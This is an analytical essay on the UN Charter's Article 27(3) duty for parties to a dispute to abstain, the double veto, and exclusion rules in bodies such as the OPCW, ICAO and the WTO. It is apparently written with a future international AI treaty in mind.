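The United States came closest to reviving the duty, in October 1978. It had admitted Ian Smith, who led the white-minority government of Southern Rhodesia, then under UN sanctions, and the Council voted on a resolution criticising that decision. The United States could have vetoed the resolution, but its delegate announced an abstention "in the spirit of Article 27(3)", without being forced to by any other member. This was a real concession, but the phrase fell short of accepting a legal duty, and the matter was arguably a situation rather than a dispute. In 1980 Britain, which was administering Southern Rhodesia during its transition to independence, also did not vote on a resolution about that transition,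 but it gave no reason connected with Article 27(3).

In January 1992, Libya raised the objection before the Council voted on a resolution urging Libya to cooperate with investigations into the bombing of two airliners, one of them over Lockerbie in Scotland. Libya, which was not on the Council, argued that Britain, France and the United States were parties to a dispute with it over a treaty on crimes against aircraft, and that it was "inconceivable" for them to vote. Britain replied that the Council was not dealing with a dispute about that treaty, but deciding how to react to Libya's failure to answer accusations of state involvement in terrorism. All fifteen members voted in favour, though the resolution would have passed with twelve votes if Britain, France and the United States had abstained. The three may have been thinking of later cases in which their votes would matter more.

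By 2014 few governments were raising the clause. That March, Russia was preparing to annex Crimea from Ukraine and planned a referendum there. A draft resolution would have declared that the referendum had no validity. Sievers and Daws (2017), in *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)*, point out that the draft also urged the parties to seek a "peaceful resolution of this dispute", which put it within Chapter VI. The case for requiring Russia to abstain was unusually clear. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained, so the resolution would have passed if Russia had abstained too. Russia vetoed it, and no Council member objected at the meeting that Russia should not have voted.

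Security Council Report suggests two reasons for the silence. Some elected members may not have known the clause well or wanted to challenge Russia without wider support. The other permanent members may have feared that someone would later use the same argument against them. The second reason seems more important because it would apply to almost any case. The United States, Britain and France might have liked to stop a Russian veto, but each had its own veto to protect.

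Objections came later, mostly from outside the Council. Liechtenstein told the General Assembly on 27 March that Russia should have abstained. Australia, then an elected member, asked the Council in October to pay attention to the clause, and Ukraine called for it to be revived at the same meeting.

On 25 February 2022, the day after it began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that deplored its aggression and demanded the withdrawal of its forces. Eleven members voted in favour, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Again, nobody challenged Russia's right to vote before the vote took place. Afterwards, Norway said that Russia should have abstained as a party to a dispute. *Remarks by Professor Jennifer Trahan* argues that the draft arguably fell under Chapter VI, and that if members had pressed this interpretation the veto would clearly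 not have applied. The final text did not mention Chapter VII, which helps Trahan's argument. But a demand that an invading army leave is closer to what Chapter VII covers than the Crimea draft was, so Russia would have had a better answer to a challenge than in 2014.

Russia has continued to vote on the war in Ukraine. In September 2022 it vetoed a draft resolution condemning referendums it had organised in occupied parts of the country, and in February 2025 it vetoed two European amendments to an American resolution calling for a swift end to the conflict. The United States also ignored the clause in November 2022, when it and Russia both voted on a Russian complaint about biological weapons.

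### Has long neglect ended the duty?

A treaty rule can lapse through desuetude, when states stop applying it and accept that it no longer binds them. Scholars have wondered since the 1970s whether this has happened to the duty to abstain. Two weeks after the Crimea veto, Security Council Report wrote that obligatory abstentions "seem to have vanished under a tacit agreement". A related argument is that UN members have come to read the clause so narrowly that it hardly ever applies. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later practice can guide the reading of a treaty if it shows that the parties agree on what the text means.

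Those who argue that the duty to abstain has lapsed can point to how the Council has treated the rest of Article 27(3). Taken literally, "the concurring votes of the permanent members" means that all five have to vote yes. The Council has never insisted on that, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice approved its practice of adopting resolutions when permanent members chose to abstain. The Court relied on UN members' general acceptance of the practice. If practice could change the meaning of the first half of the sentence, perhaps it could also end the duty to abstain in the second half.

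No member disagreed when the Council's president announced in 1947 that a voluntary abstention was not a veto, but governments have objected for decades to members voting on their own disputes. The Council's fifteen members also cannot give up a Charter rule on behalf of all 193 UN states. Their silence in March 2014 is therefore poor evidence that states outside the Council, such as Liechtenstein and Ukraine, had agreed to drop the rule.

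The excuses of states that voted also suggest that the duty still holds. These states usually argued that the matter was not a dispute, or that it did not fall under Chapter VI, as Britain did over Lockerbie. A state that thought the duty had lapsed would not need these arguments. France's reply over Mayotte is the only known case of a member openly questioning the rule itself.

Complaints have also become more frequent since 2022. In February 2023 Ecuador, then an elected member of the Council, demanded an end to the "abuse and partial application" of the clause. That month the five Nordic countries called for stronger practice under it, and in April Germany told the General Assembly that Russia had violated it. Sierra Leone raised it in the Council in January 2024. In November 2024 Slovenia, also an elected member, said in the General Assembly that states should apply it "strictly and consistently".

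In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Pact for the Future, a statement of aims for international cooperation, which calls for full implementation of the Charter, including Article 27(3). Russia had tried to amend the Pact, but its amendment was about intergovernmental decision-making and interference in domestic affairs. The Pact is the nearest thing to a recent statement on Article 27(3) by the whole UN membership, and it is difficult to reconcile with a tacit agreement to abandon the duty to abstain. It is not conclusive, because Article 27(3) also contains the veto, and a permanent member could claim that it had endorsed both and conceded nothing new.

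Demand for Council members to respect the duty to abstain is growing mainly among states that are not on the Council and so cannot vote there. At the Council's debate on its working methods on 14 November 2025, nine speakers called for members to respect it: Austria, Estonia, Italy, Liechtenstein, Paraguay, Singapore, Spain, Luxembourg for the three Benelux countries, and Switzerland for a group of 27 states that campaigns for a more accountable Council. No speaker for a Council member did so, although Denmark and Slovenia were on the Council and belonged to the Swiss-led group.

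Kato (2025) argues in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council* that the rule is still legally valid. Security Council Report quotes his conclusion that there is "no tacit agreement or custom" in favour of ending it. Kato also argues that members cannot escape the duty to abstain by calling a matter a situation, because a dispute can exist within a broader situation. This argument is persuasive for Crimea, where there was plainly a dispute over territory within the broader situation.

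Peters goes further and argues, following Milano, that states can return to a broader reading of the clause, though she accepts that practice may have narrowed it. She would interpret "dispute" broadly because the clause exists to stop states from judging their own cases. She would also treat a veto as an abstention if a permanent member used it to shield its own manifest aggression from condemnation. She bases this on the duty to exercise legal rights in good faith and on the rule that no state may depart from the ban on aggression.

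Andreas Zimmermann, who wrote a leading commentary on Article 27, objects that the Charter distinguishes disputes from situations throughout, and that a situation has no "parties" who could be required to abstain. Sydney Bailey, a historian of the Council, thought it plausible that the drafters had left the word "situation" out of the clause by mistake. Zimmermann's reading fits the text better. A possible drafting mistake in 1945 is a weak reason to add a word to the Charter, particularly when the Soviet Union accepted the clause only as a limited exception to the veto. Peters's argument about aggression would also help little against a state whose company had built a dangerous model, since that state would not have attacked anyone.

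On balance, the duty to abstain has survived. Despite overwhelming evidence that it has been neglected, there is little evidence that UN members agreed to end it, and the protests since 2014 have weakened that evidence further. The duty is still hard to enforce, because a permanent member that has watched others vote on their own disputes for sixty years could fairly complain if the Council suddenly applied the clause to it alone.

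Several lawyers have therefore looked for ways to revive the practice gradually. Trahan (2023), in *The Role of the UN Security Council & General Assembly*, urges states to make more use of the clause over Ukraine. Milano has suggested that the Council formally state that it is resuming the practice, though the permanent members are unlikely to agree. The General Assembly could instead pass a resolution defining a "dispute" and a "party". Security Council Report warns that vague compromise wording might give states a new excuse to ignore the duty.

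Larry Johnson, a former UN lawyer, makes a simpler proposal, which is that drafters name Chapter VI in the text of a resolution. Resolutions under Chapter VII customarily name their chapter, but those under Chapter VI do not, so a party can more easily claim that the duty to abstain does not apply. Security Council Report also suggests a joint statement that any UN member could sign, promising to abstain from votes on its own disputes. Elected members would lose little by signing, as India and Pakistan showed.

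## Who decides that a state is a party, and can that state veto the decision?

Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but it does not say who decides which states are parties. This hardly mattered while members such as India and Pakistan chose to abstain. Once a member insists on voting, someone has to rule that it may not, and a permanent member will claim that it can veto the ruling. Sievers and Daws record that in July 2016 Ukraine, then an elected member of the Council, complained that others still "blatantly ignored" the clause and asked for clear procedures for applying it. The Council has not adopted any.

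### From an objection to a ruling

If a draft resolution would have the Council investigate a permanent member's conduct, another member, most likely an elected one, has to object to the accused state's vote before the voting starts. In 1976, members challenged France's vote on Mayotte only after its veto, which was too late.

The objection goes first to the Council's president, an office that passes to a different member each month. Under the Council's provisional rules of procedure, the president rules on a procedural objection at once, and the ruling stands unless the Council overrules it. Presidents have occasionally ruled on the duty to abstain, usually finding that there was no dispute or that the decision did not fall under Chapter VI. No member has challenged such a ruling before the vote on a draft resolution. If the accused state holds the presidency that month, the rules let its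 own delegate decide whether to give up the chair for that item.

If members contest the point, the Council must settle it. The International Court of Justice took this view in 1971, in the same opinion that approved voluntary abstentions. The Council had asked the Court about the legal consequences of South Africa's refusal to leave Namibia. South Africa argued that the request was invalid, partly because Council members who were parties to its dispute had voted on it. The Court rejected this argument. The Council had taken up Namibia as a "situation", and in the Court's view the duty to abstain requires a "prior determination" by the Council that a dispute exists and that particular members are parties to it.

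That makes the duty weaker than its wording suggests. The Charter requires a party to abstain but doesn't say that the Council must first find that the state is a party, and Argentina abstained in 1960 without any such finding. The text and the opinion are consistent if a state can apply the duty to itself, while other states can impose it only through a Council decision. But the Council has never formally voted on whether a dispute exists or who its parties are.

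The Security Council might also have to decide whether the draft falls under Chapter VI. Members usually settle this in private talks before anyone formally submits a text. Security Council Report notes that they sometimes leave the legal basis vague deliberately, because divided members find a vague text easier to accept. An accused state can then argue that the draft belongs under Chapter VII, where it may vote.

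### The double veto

Permanent members can veto substantive decisions but not procedural ones, and the Charter doesn't say what happens when members disagree about whether a decision is procedural. The four powers that sponsored the San Francisco conference said in a joint statement there that this preliminary question is itself open to a veto.

A permanent member can therefore use its veto twice, first to stop the others from treating a proposal as procedural and then to defeat the proposal. The Soviet Union did this in May 1948, when other members wanted a sub-committee to hear evidence about the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. They argued that appointing one was procedural. The Soviet Union vetoed that classification and then vetoed the sub-committee.

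The same method would let a permanent member escape the duty to abstain with three negative votes and no ally. Suppose eleven members want to investigate a permanent member, and one of them proposes a finding that the accused state is a party to a dispute. The supporters call the finding procedural. The accused state votes against treating it as procedural, then vetoes the finding itself as substantive. Since the Council has made no "prior determination", the accused state is free to vote on the investigation, and it vetoes that too. Nigel White, an international lawyer who examined the problem in 2023, thought it highly unlikely that a permanent member would ever let the Council find that it was a party.

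Council presidents have twice overridden a veto on the preliminary question. In September 1950 the Council voted to invite Communist China to a debate on Taiwan. The Nationalist government, which then held China's permanent seat, claimed that its negative vote was a veto, and that it could also veto any decision to call the invitation procedural. The British president ruled that the invitation was procedural. The Nationalist delegate challenged the ruling, but nobody voted to overturn it, so it stood. In September 1959 the Italian president similarly ruled that the Council had validly appointed a sub-committee to look into fighting in Laos, despite the Soviet Union's negative vote.

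The Laos case suggests that the Council can establish facts over a permanent member's objection, but it is more than sixty years old, and lawyers now generally regard a decision to investigate as substantive. Neither president ruled on whether a state was a party to a dispute, and in both cases the objecting government was isolated among the permanent members.

### Ways around the double veto

Andreas Zimmermann reads "situation" in a way that counts against a broad duty to abstain, but he thinks the double veto must not apply to this clause. If a permanent member could veto the finding that it is a party, he argues, the duty would be useless against the members whose abstention matters most. He takes the same view of a vote on whether a draft falls under Chapter VI or Chapter VII. The Permanent Court reasoned similarly in its Mosul opinion.

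Zimmermann has the stronger legal argument. The four powers did claim a veto over preliminary questions without making an exception for this clause. But in the same statement they defended the rule that parties must abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, and they can hardly have meant their veto claim to defeat that rule. To put Zimmermann's argument into practice, a president would have to announce that the finding had passed despite a permanent member's negative vote, and enough other members would have to let the announcement stand. An elected member holding the presidency would risk a quarrel with a great power, while a permanent member would be making a ruling that others could later use against it.

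In *The Law of the United Nations* (1950), the legal theorist Hans Kelsen argued that a vote cast by a party in breach of the clause is illegal and "must not be counted". The League Council had treated the British and Turkish votes over Mosul this way, though only after a court had told it to. Kelsen's argument settles what should happen to an unlawful vote, but not who decides that it is unlawful.

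Trahan (2022), in *Vetoes and the UN Charter*, examines vetoes that block action on genocide and other atrocities. She argues that permanent members get all their powers from the Charter and so must use them within its limits. She then asks whether a veto that breaks those limits is void, meaning it never had legal effect, or voidable, meaning it stands until someone with authority sets it aside. The distinction matters just as much when a party votes in its own dispute. The president can leave out a void vote when announcing the result, but a voidable veto holds until, say, a court rules against it, which may happen after the crisis is over.

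Following Kelsen would require the other four permanent members to accept a resolution that the fifth had voted against, knowing that the Council might ignore their own votes next time. Some would give up more than others. By Security Council Report's count, the Soviet Union and Russia had cast 155 vetoes by the end of 2025 and the United States 94, while Britain and France have cast none since 1989. The United States has used its veto most often to protect Israel. It could argue that it was not a party to Israel's disputes, so a precedent limited to a state's own disputes might restrict it less than its total suggests. But members have argued before that strong support for one side makes a state a party, and an American government would expect to hear that argument again.

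The third answer is to ask the International Court of Justice. The Security Council and the General Assembly can both request an advisory opinion, which is authoritative but not binding. The Security Council has requested only one, the Namibia opinion, and Security Council Report expects many permanent members to strongly resist another. The Assembly is more likely to request one, since no state has a veto there, and Trahan has suggested that it ask about the duty to abstain. Most states voting for such a request would give up very little, because they have no veto and seldom sit on the Council.

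An opinion from the Court would make it harder for a president to refuse to rule and easier for elected members to back a ruling. Asking for one would also be risky because, as Security Council Report points out, governments can negotiate the wording of a resolution but cannot control what judges write. The Court might side with Zimmermann, or it might repeat that the Council must first find that a dispute exists and say nothing about the veto, which would give permanent members a new authority to cite. Even a favourable opinion would need a president and nine members willing to act on it.

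On 27 March 2026, Liechtenstein and 13 other states circulated a draft General Assembly resolution that defines "party to a dispute" and calls on Security Council members to apply the term, according to Security Council Report. The draft also invites the Council to send the Assembly a special report when it invokes the term. An agreed definition would leave a permanent member with fewer excuses, and reporting might embarrass it, but the member could still veto a decision on whether the definition fits a particular state.

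### Russia's complaint about biological weapons

Arms control came closest to testing the duty to abstain in 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. The 1972 treaty bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A 2001 draft protocol would have provided for laboratory visits and independent investigations, but the United States rejected it. That leaves Article VI, which lets any member state take a complaint to the Security Council, with all possible evidence, and obliges every member state to cooperate if the Council investigates. During the original negotiations, a proposal that the five permanent members give up their veto over such investigations failed.

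Russia had been making claims about "biolabs" for years and escalated its campaign in 2022, according to Lentzos's *Biological weapon allegations*, a section of a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute yearbook. In March, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia told the Council that the US defence department was financing and supervising at least 30 laboratories there, and that scientists in them were trying to make diseases such as plague and anthrax more dangerous. The United States denied this, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

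Russia began with Article V of the treaty, under which member states consult one another about problems. *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that states can use this route to seek specialised assistance without risking a Council veto. Eighty-nine states met in Geneva from 5 to 9 September 2022, in only the second such formal meeting. A small group supported Russia, a larger group rejected its claims as fabricated, and a third group of similar size took no clear side. The chair reported no consensus on the outcome, so the meeting could not settle the facts even though no state had cast a veto.

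On 24 October Russia lodged the first complaint under the treaty's Article VI. It also submitted a draft resolution to set up a commission of all fifteen Council members, which would have had four weeks to investigate and report with recommendations. The draft left open who would chair the commission and how it would work. Russia and the United States would both have sat on it, so the accuser and the accused would have helped investigate the complaint as well as vote on it.

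On 2 November, Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and all ten elected members abstained, according to the meeting record, the UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security* (2022). Lentzos writes that Council members voted against the proposal, but only three did. Ukraine had no seat on the Council, so it could not vote. No speaker mentioned Article 27(3), although Russia and the United States, the two main parties to the quarrel, had both just voted.

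The case for requiring them to abstain was fairly good. One member state had accused two others of breaking a treaty, and they denied it, which is close to the ordinary meaning of a dispute. Russia's draft did not mention Chapter VII and asked only for an investigation, which Chapter VI expressly allows. The United States could have pointed out that the Council was meeting under the agenda item "Threats to international peace and security", which sounds like Chapter VII, but an agenda title is weak evidence of what a draft resolution would do.

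Russia's draft would have failed even if Russia and the United States had both abstained. It received two of the nine votes it needed, and the president gave that as the reason it failed. If both had abstained, only China would have voted in favour, with Britain and France against and twelve members abstaining.

The United States could have abstained at no risk, cited the clause and challenged Russia to do the same, and this could have changed later cases. Russia would almost certainly have refused, but the Council would have had to discuss the duty to abstain in a case where the outcome was not in doubt. The United States probably did not try this because someone would have cited its abstention against it when its vote did matter.

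Suppose instead that Russia had brought strong evidence and that all ten elected members had joined China. If both parties had abstained, the draft would have had eleven votes. The United States could not then have blocked the investigation, though Britain or France could have vetoed it on the United States' behalf. If the United States had voted, its veto would have blocked the investigation however strong the evidence was.

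A government in the American position could object that this rewards false accusations, because a hostile state could remove the accused state's vote just by lodging a complaint. The 2022 complaint is a good test of that worry, since most of the Council thought it baseless. Mexico, Ireland, Albania, Norway, Brazil and Ghana all found the evidence inadequate, and Russia's draft would have failed badly even without the American vote. An accuser on the Council also has to abstain and still persuade nine other members. The worry would be more serious in a body where the accuser could count on a majority, and other governments might find a complaint about an AI model harder to assess than the 2022 complaint.

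Mexico told the UN Security Council that no state could be "judge and jury" of a commission that claimed to be independent, and that the commission should exclude Russia because it was a party to the war in Ukraine. Mexico did not mention the American seat on the commission. Norway called it "deeply problematic" that Russia had both made the complaint and written the draft resolution.

Norway's point is also a difficulty for Kato, who proposes that the Council use the draft resolution to determine who the parties are. The Council would then not need a separate finding, which the accused state could veto. But whoever writes the draft could influence who counts as a party. Russia could have written a text that named the United States and Ukraine as parties but described Russia only as a concerned member of the treaty. Members would need to read such a draft critically, and somebody would still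 have to stop the accused state from voting on it.

### Finding the facts and enforcing the treaty

The Council would normally deal with a complaint of this kind in two stages. It first decides whether to investigate. Article 34, in Chapter VI, lets it investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to one, to find out whether it is likely to endanger peace. The Council does not have to establish beforehand that a threat exists. A permanent member that is a party to the dispute must abstain.

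In the second stage, the Council considers the investigators' report and decides what to do. A party would still have to abstain if the Council only recommended terms of settlement. But to impose sanctions or order a state to stop, the Council has to find a threat to peace and act under Chapter VII, where parties are allowed to vote. A permanent member that investigators had caught making biological weapons could therefore lawfully veto any sanctions against itself.

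The line between the stages is not fixed. Since the end of the Cold War, the Council has set up some inquiries under Chapter VII, mostly into grave violations of human rights and the laws of war. An accused permanent member could therefore escape the duty to abstain by arguing that the allegation is too serious for Chapter VI. Sponsors who want investigators to have compulsory access would need a draft under Chapter VII, which would restore the veto. The Biological Weapons Convention eases this problem by requiring its members to cooperate with an investigation that the Council has started under Chapter VI. A treaty on AI could include the same duty.

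If the Council ever voted on whether to investigate an American or Chinese model, the home state could abstain and still veto a later order to halt, which might make it somewhat more willing to abstain. But a report confirming that the model had crossed a capability threshold could do a lot of damage even without sanctions, because customers might leave and other governments could ban the model under their own laws. A home state that foresaw this would try to block the investigation, and it could do so with the double veto.

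Several speakers in November 2022 wanted fact-finding to be done outside the Council. India and Brazil called for a binding protocol to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and Mexico wanted the treaty's members to begin work on a genuine verification mechanism. Even China, which had voted for Russia's commission, asked for talks on a protocol to resume. Norway defended the independence of a separate procedure that lets the UN secretary-general investigate the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons without facing a veto in the Council. That procedure covers only the use of weapons, so it would not have covered Russia's claim about what scientists were developing in laboratories.

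## Which other bodies exclude the interested state, and are those rules obeyed?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, unlike the treaty on biological weapons, provides for inspectors. Its members can send them to a suspect site at a few hours' notice, and the accused state has no vote on whether they go. Similar rules exist for aviation, ozone, bribery and African conflicts, and where there is evidence, states have usually obeyed them. But a government can sit out a vote as required and then ignore the decision, or find another decision that it can still block.

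### Chemical weapons inspections

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitors the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. Its main decision-making body between annual conferences is an Executive Council of 41 member states.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member state request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The inspected state cannot refuse, and may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours of receiving the request, three quarters of all its members vote to reject it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state takes part in this decision.

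The treaty therefore combines a reverse vote with an exclusion rule, and the reverse vote matters far more. Three quarters of 41 is 31, so the inspected state would need 31 other governments to vote to stop the inspection within half a day. A member that abstains, or whose ambassador cannot get instructions in time, in effect helps the inspection go ahead. Excluding the inspected state makes little difference, and excluding the requesting state makes none, because it would hardly vote to stop an inspection it had asked for.

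The request names the two states that must stay out of the decision, so the Council avoids the arguments the UN Security Council has over which states are parties to a dispute.

The exclusion ends once the inspectors have reported. The Executive Council then considers whether the inspected state broke the treaty, and Article IX gives both that state and the one that requested the inspection the right to participate in the review. The Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of all its members. An accused state that sits on the Council can argue its case, and Article IX does not bar it from voting.

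The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reported in July 2025 that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty came into force. Governments have still made many accusations. In October 2026, for example, the British foreign ministry (FCDO) used its *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* to accuse Russia of using Novichok nerve agents in Britain and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and of systematically using toxic chemicals in Ukraine. The director-general of the OPCW (2025) told the Council in October 2025 that the agency's staff have no power to start an investigation on their own.

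Governments probably hold back from requesting inspections because a request may require them to reveal intelligence, an inspection that finds nothing would seem to clear the accused state, and the target might retaliate with a request of its own. If the Council decides that a request was an abuse, it can also consider making the requesting state pay some of the cost.

Members have also had less confrontational options. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, Britain invited OPCW experts to identify the substance, which it could do without anyone else's consent. The experts confirmed Britain's identification but did not say who had made the substance. Russia, then on the Executive Council, proposed a joint investigation with Britain. It could vote for its own proposal because the exclusion covers only the decision to stop a challenge inspection. The proposal failed by 15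 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions.

The law-journal note *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018. Instead, they bombed Syrian sites a week after a suspected chemical attack on the town of Douma. A request would have been lawful and much less dangerous, but it might not have secured access for inspectors. OPCW inspectors were already trying to reach Douma that month. Britain said Syria and Russia had not let them in, while Russia blamed the air strikes for the delay, according to TRT World's *US says Russia 'may have tampered' with attack site in Syria*.

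An AI agreement that copied Article IX almost word for word could have the same result. If only governments could request an inspection of a developer, each might prefer to let another make the accusation. An inspectorate that could start its own inquiries would not need a government to accuse anyone, though states would probably resist giving it that power.

### Aviation disputes and flight MH17

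Members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, have used their exclusion rule. Under Article 84 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the ICAO Council decides disputes about the treaty that the states concerned cannot settle by negotiation. The article, reproduced in ICAO's *Settlement of disputes under Chapter XVIII of the Chicago Convention*, bars a Council member from voting on "any dispute to which it is a party". Article 53 repeats this ban but lets any state join the discussion, without a vote, when a question especially affects its interests.

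On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), under the Chicago Convention article that bans using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. A year later the Council decided it had jurisdiction (Dreyfus and Wong, 2023). Russia said in June 2024 that it would take no further part because it did not recognise that jurisdiction, according to Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines* (2025).

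On 12 May 2025 the ICAO Council voted that Russia had broken its obligations. ICAO (2025) called this the Council's first decision on the merits of a dispute between member states. A large majority voted in favour, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025). The Council voted behind closed doors, and Bernama (2025) reported that it had not disclosed the full results.

The bar on voting did not affect Russia when the Council ruled against it, because Russia had failed to win re-election to the 36-member Council in October 2022. The Netherlands was not a member in 2025 either. Australia, one of the accusers, was a member, so it was the only party the bar kept from voting.

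In another recent case, the bar again took votes only from accusers. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom brought proceedings against Iran after Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. Canada and the United Kingdom sat on the Council and lost their votes, while Iran had no seat. The Council rejected Iran's objection to its jurisdiction on 17 March 2025, and Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice in April with its *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2025).

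A dispute over Qatar gives better evidence that accused states obey the rule. In 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft, and Qatar complained to the Council. In June 2018 the Council rejected the four states' objection to its jurisdiction by 23 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions. Those 33 members are the full Council of 36 minus Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, the three accused states that had seats. The four states appealed, and the International Court of Justice ruled against them in 2020. Three more votes against would not have changed the Council's decision, so the three states gave up little by obeying the rule.

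The United States came close to being the accused state after one of its warships shot down Iran Air flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 people. Iran took the matter to the ICAO Council, which deplored the incident in 1989 but did not condemn the United States. When Iran went to the International Court of Justice, the United States argued that the Council had never decided a dispute under Article 84. The two states settled in 1996, before the Court ruled on that argument. Evidently, in ICAO as in the Security Council, a great power can contest whether a matter counts as a formal dispute.

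Russia has rejected the MH17 decision and appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September 2025. The grounds summarised by the American Society of International Law (ASIL) include the claim that the Chicago Convention does not apply during armed conflict and objections to how the Council handled evidence, but none concerns the bar on voting. ASIL dates the Council's finding to 30 June 2025, the day the Council issued its written decision, according to *1528th Meeting of the Permanent Council 17 July 2025* (2025) by the Netherlands' Permanent Representation to the OSCE.

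An appeal immediately benefits the losing state because, under Article 86 of the Chicago Convention, it suspends a decision of this kind until the Court has ruled. Russia filed its written argument on 29 June 2026 and was still pursuing the case in November, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). An AI agreement with a similar clause would let the home state delay a halt for a year or more without casting a vote, and developers could build several new models in that time.

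Russia also objects to who made the decision. In TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman complained that the Council's members represent governments and are not independent judges, and that they ruled without properly studying the evidence. The second claim is hard to assess because the Council deliberated in private, but the first is true. Even when the parties are excluded, their allies and rivals still vote, a problem the European Union has also had in its Article 7 procedure against its own members.

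Russia has itself used Article 84, against 37 states that closed their airspace to it or imposed aviation sanctions after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. *Moscow's Diplomatic Moves in Montreal* warns that this case may test whether the Council can reach a decision. Any accused states on the Council lose their votes, but a decision still needs a majority of all 36 members. An exclusion rule written for disputes between two or three states may therefore leave too few votes for a decision when one side is a large coalition.

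### Ozone, bribery and African conflicts

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. When a state may have missed its targets, a committee of ten elected states examines the case and sends recommendations to a meeting of all the parties. Under a procedure the parties adopted in 1992, a state involved in a matter may not help draft or adopt the committee's recommendations on it, even if that state sits on the committee. It may still explain itself to the committee and take part in the full meeting's final decision.

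The main test came in 1995, when Russia admitted it would miss the 1996 deadline for giving up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The committee recommended helping Russia on certain conditions, including limits on its CFC exports. Russia objected to the limits at the full meeting that December, but the other parties adopted the decision anyway. This was in effect consensus minus one, though the written exclusion rule covered only the committee.

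Russia stopped producing CFCs in 2000, after foreign governments agreed to help pay to close the factories. The money probably mattered more than the vote. The collapse of the Soviet economy had also shrunk the industry, and Russia had never said it wanted to make CFCs indefinitely. Still, the other parties disregarded a great power's objection, and it stayed in the treaty and eventually did what they had asked.

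In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 were unexpectedly rising, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China using air measurements from South Korea and Japan. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. The parties to the Montreal Protocol never formally found China in breach, so the exclusion rule played no part. China had to respond to evidence that other countries could gather from outside its borders, but nobody can measure an unreleased AI model that way.

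The 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires its members to prosecute companies that bribe foreign officials. Its Working Group on Bribery, which includes all the members, evaluates each country in turn. Examiners from two other countries visit, question officials and draft a report, which the whole group then discusses and adopts. The evaluated country can argue over the wording, but it cannot block the report or keep the group from publishing it.

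Britain tested this arrangement after December 2006, when its Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by the British company BAE Systems. The government said that continuing would endanger Saudi cooperation against terrorism. The Working Group ordered an additional review of Britain and in October 2008 published a harsh report calling for new legislation. Parliament passed the Bribery Act in 2010. British reformers had wanted such a law since the 1990s, so the report strengthened an existing campaign. The Serious Fraud Office did not reopen the Saudi case.

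The United States has accepted the same evaluations, but it had little reason to block the most recent full report on it, in 2020, which praised its record of prosecutions. China has not joined the convention.

The African Union applies the exclusion rule to questions of war and peace. Its Peace and Security Council has fifteen elected members and no vetoes. Under Article 8(9) of the Council's founding protocol, a member that is party to a conflict or situation may present its case but must then withdraw from both the discussion and the decision. Because the rule covers situations as well as conflicts, a member can't avoid it by calling a dispute a "situation", as members of the UN Security Council have done to avoid their duty to abstain.

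Burundi was a member of the African council in 2015, when its president's decision to seek a third term set off months of violence. Article 8(9) therefore required it to withdraw when the council discussed the crisis. On 17 December the council authorised a force of 5,000 to protect civilians and gave Burundi 96 hours to accept it. Burundi refused, and its president threatened to fight the troops if they came. The council had said it would ask the African Union's heads of state to approve the force without Burundi's consent. At their summit in January 2016, they chose to send a delegation for talks instead.

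Burundi had no vote on the force, but its refusal and threat were enough to stop the deployment. At the same summit, members elected it to another term on the Peace and Security Council. It is hard to check whether other members obey Article 8(9), because the council usually meets in private.

### How the United States found another decision to block

The World Trade Organization (WTO) shows most clearly how a state that loses one way of blocking a ruling can find another. Under its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, expert panels heard complaints that a member had broken trade rules. A panel's report had legal force only if the members adopted it by consensus, so the losing state could block it. Many losing states let reports through, partly because they expected to bring cases of their own. But the European Community blocked two reports against its banana import rules,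 in 1993 and 1994.

When the WTO began work in 1995, its members replaced this arrangement with a reverse vote. They now adopt a panel report unless every member present agrees to reject it or one of the parties appeals, so the loser needs the winner's vote to stop a report. In return for giving up the power to block reports, members gained the right to appeal to a new Appellate Body of seven judges. Members adopt its rulings by the same reverse vote.

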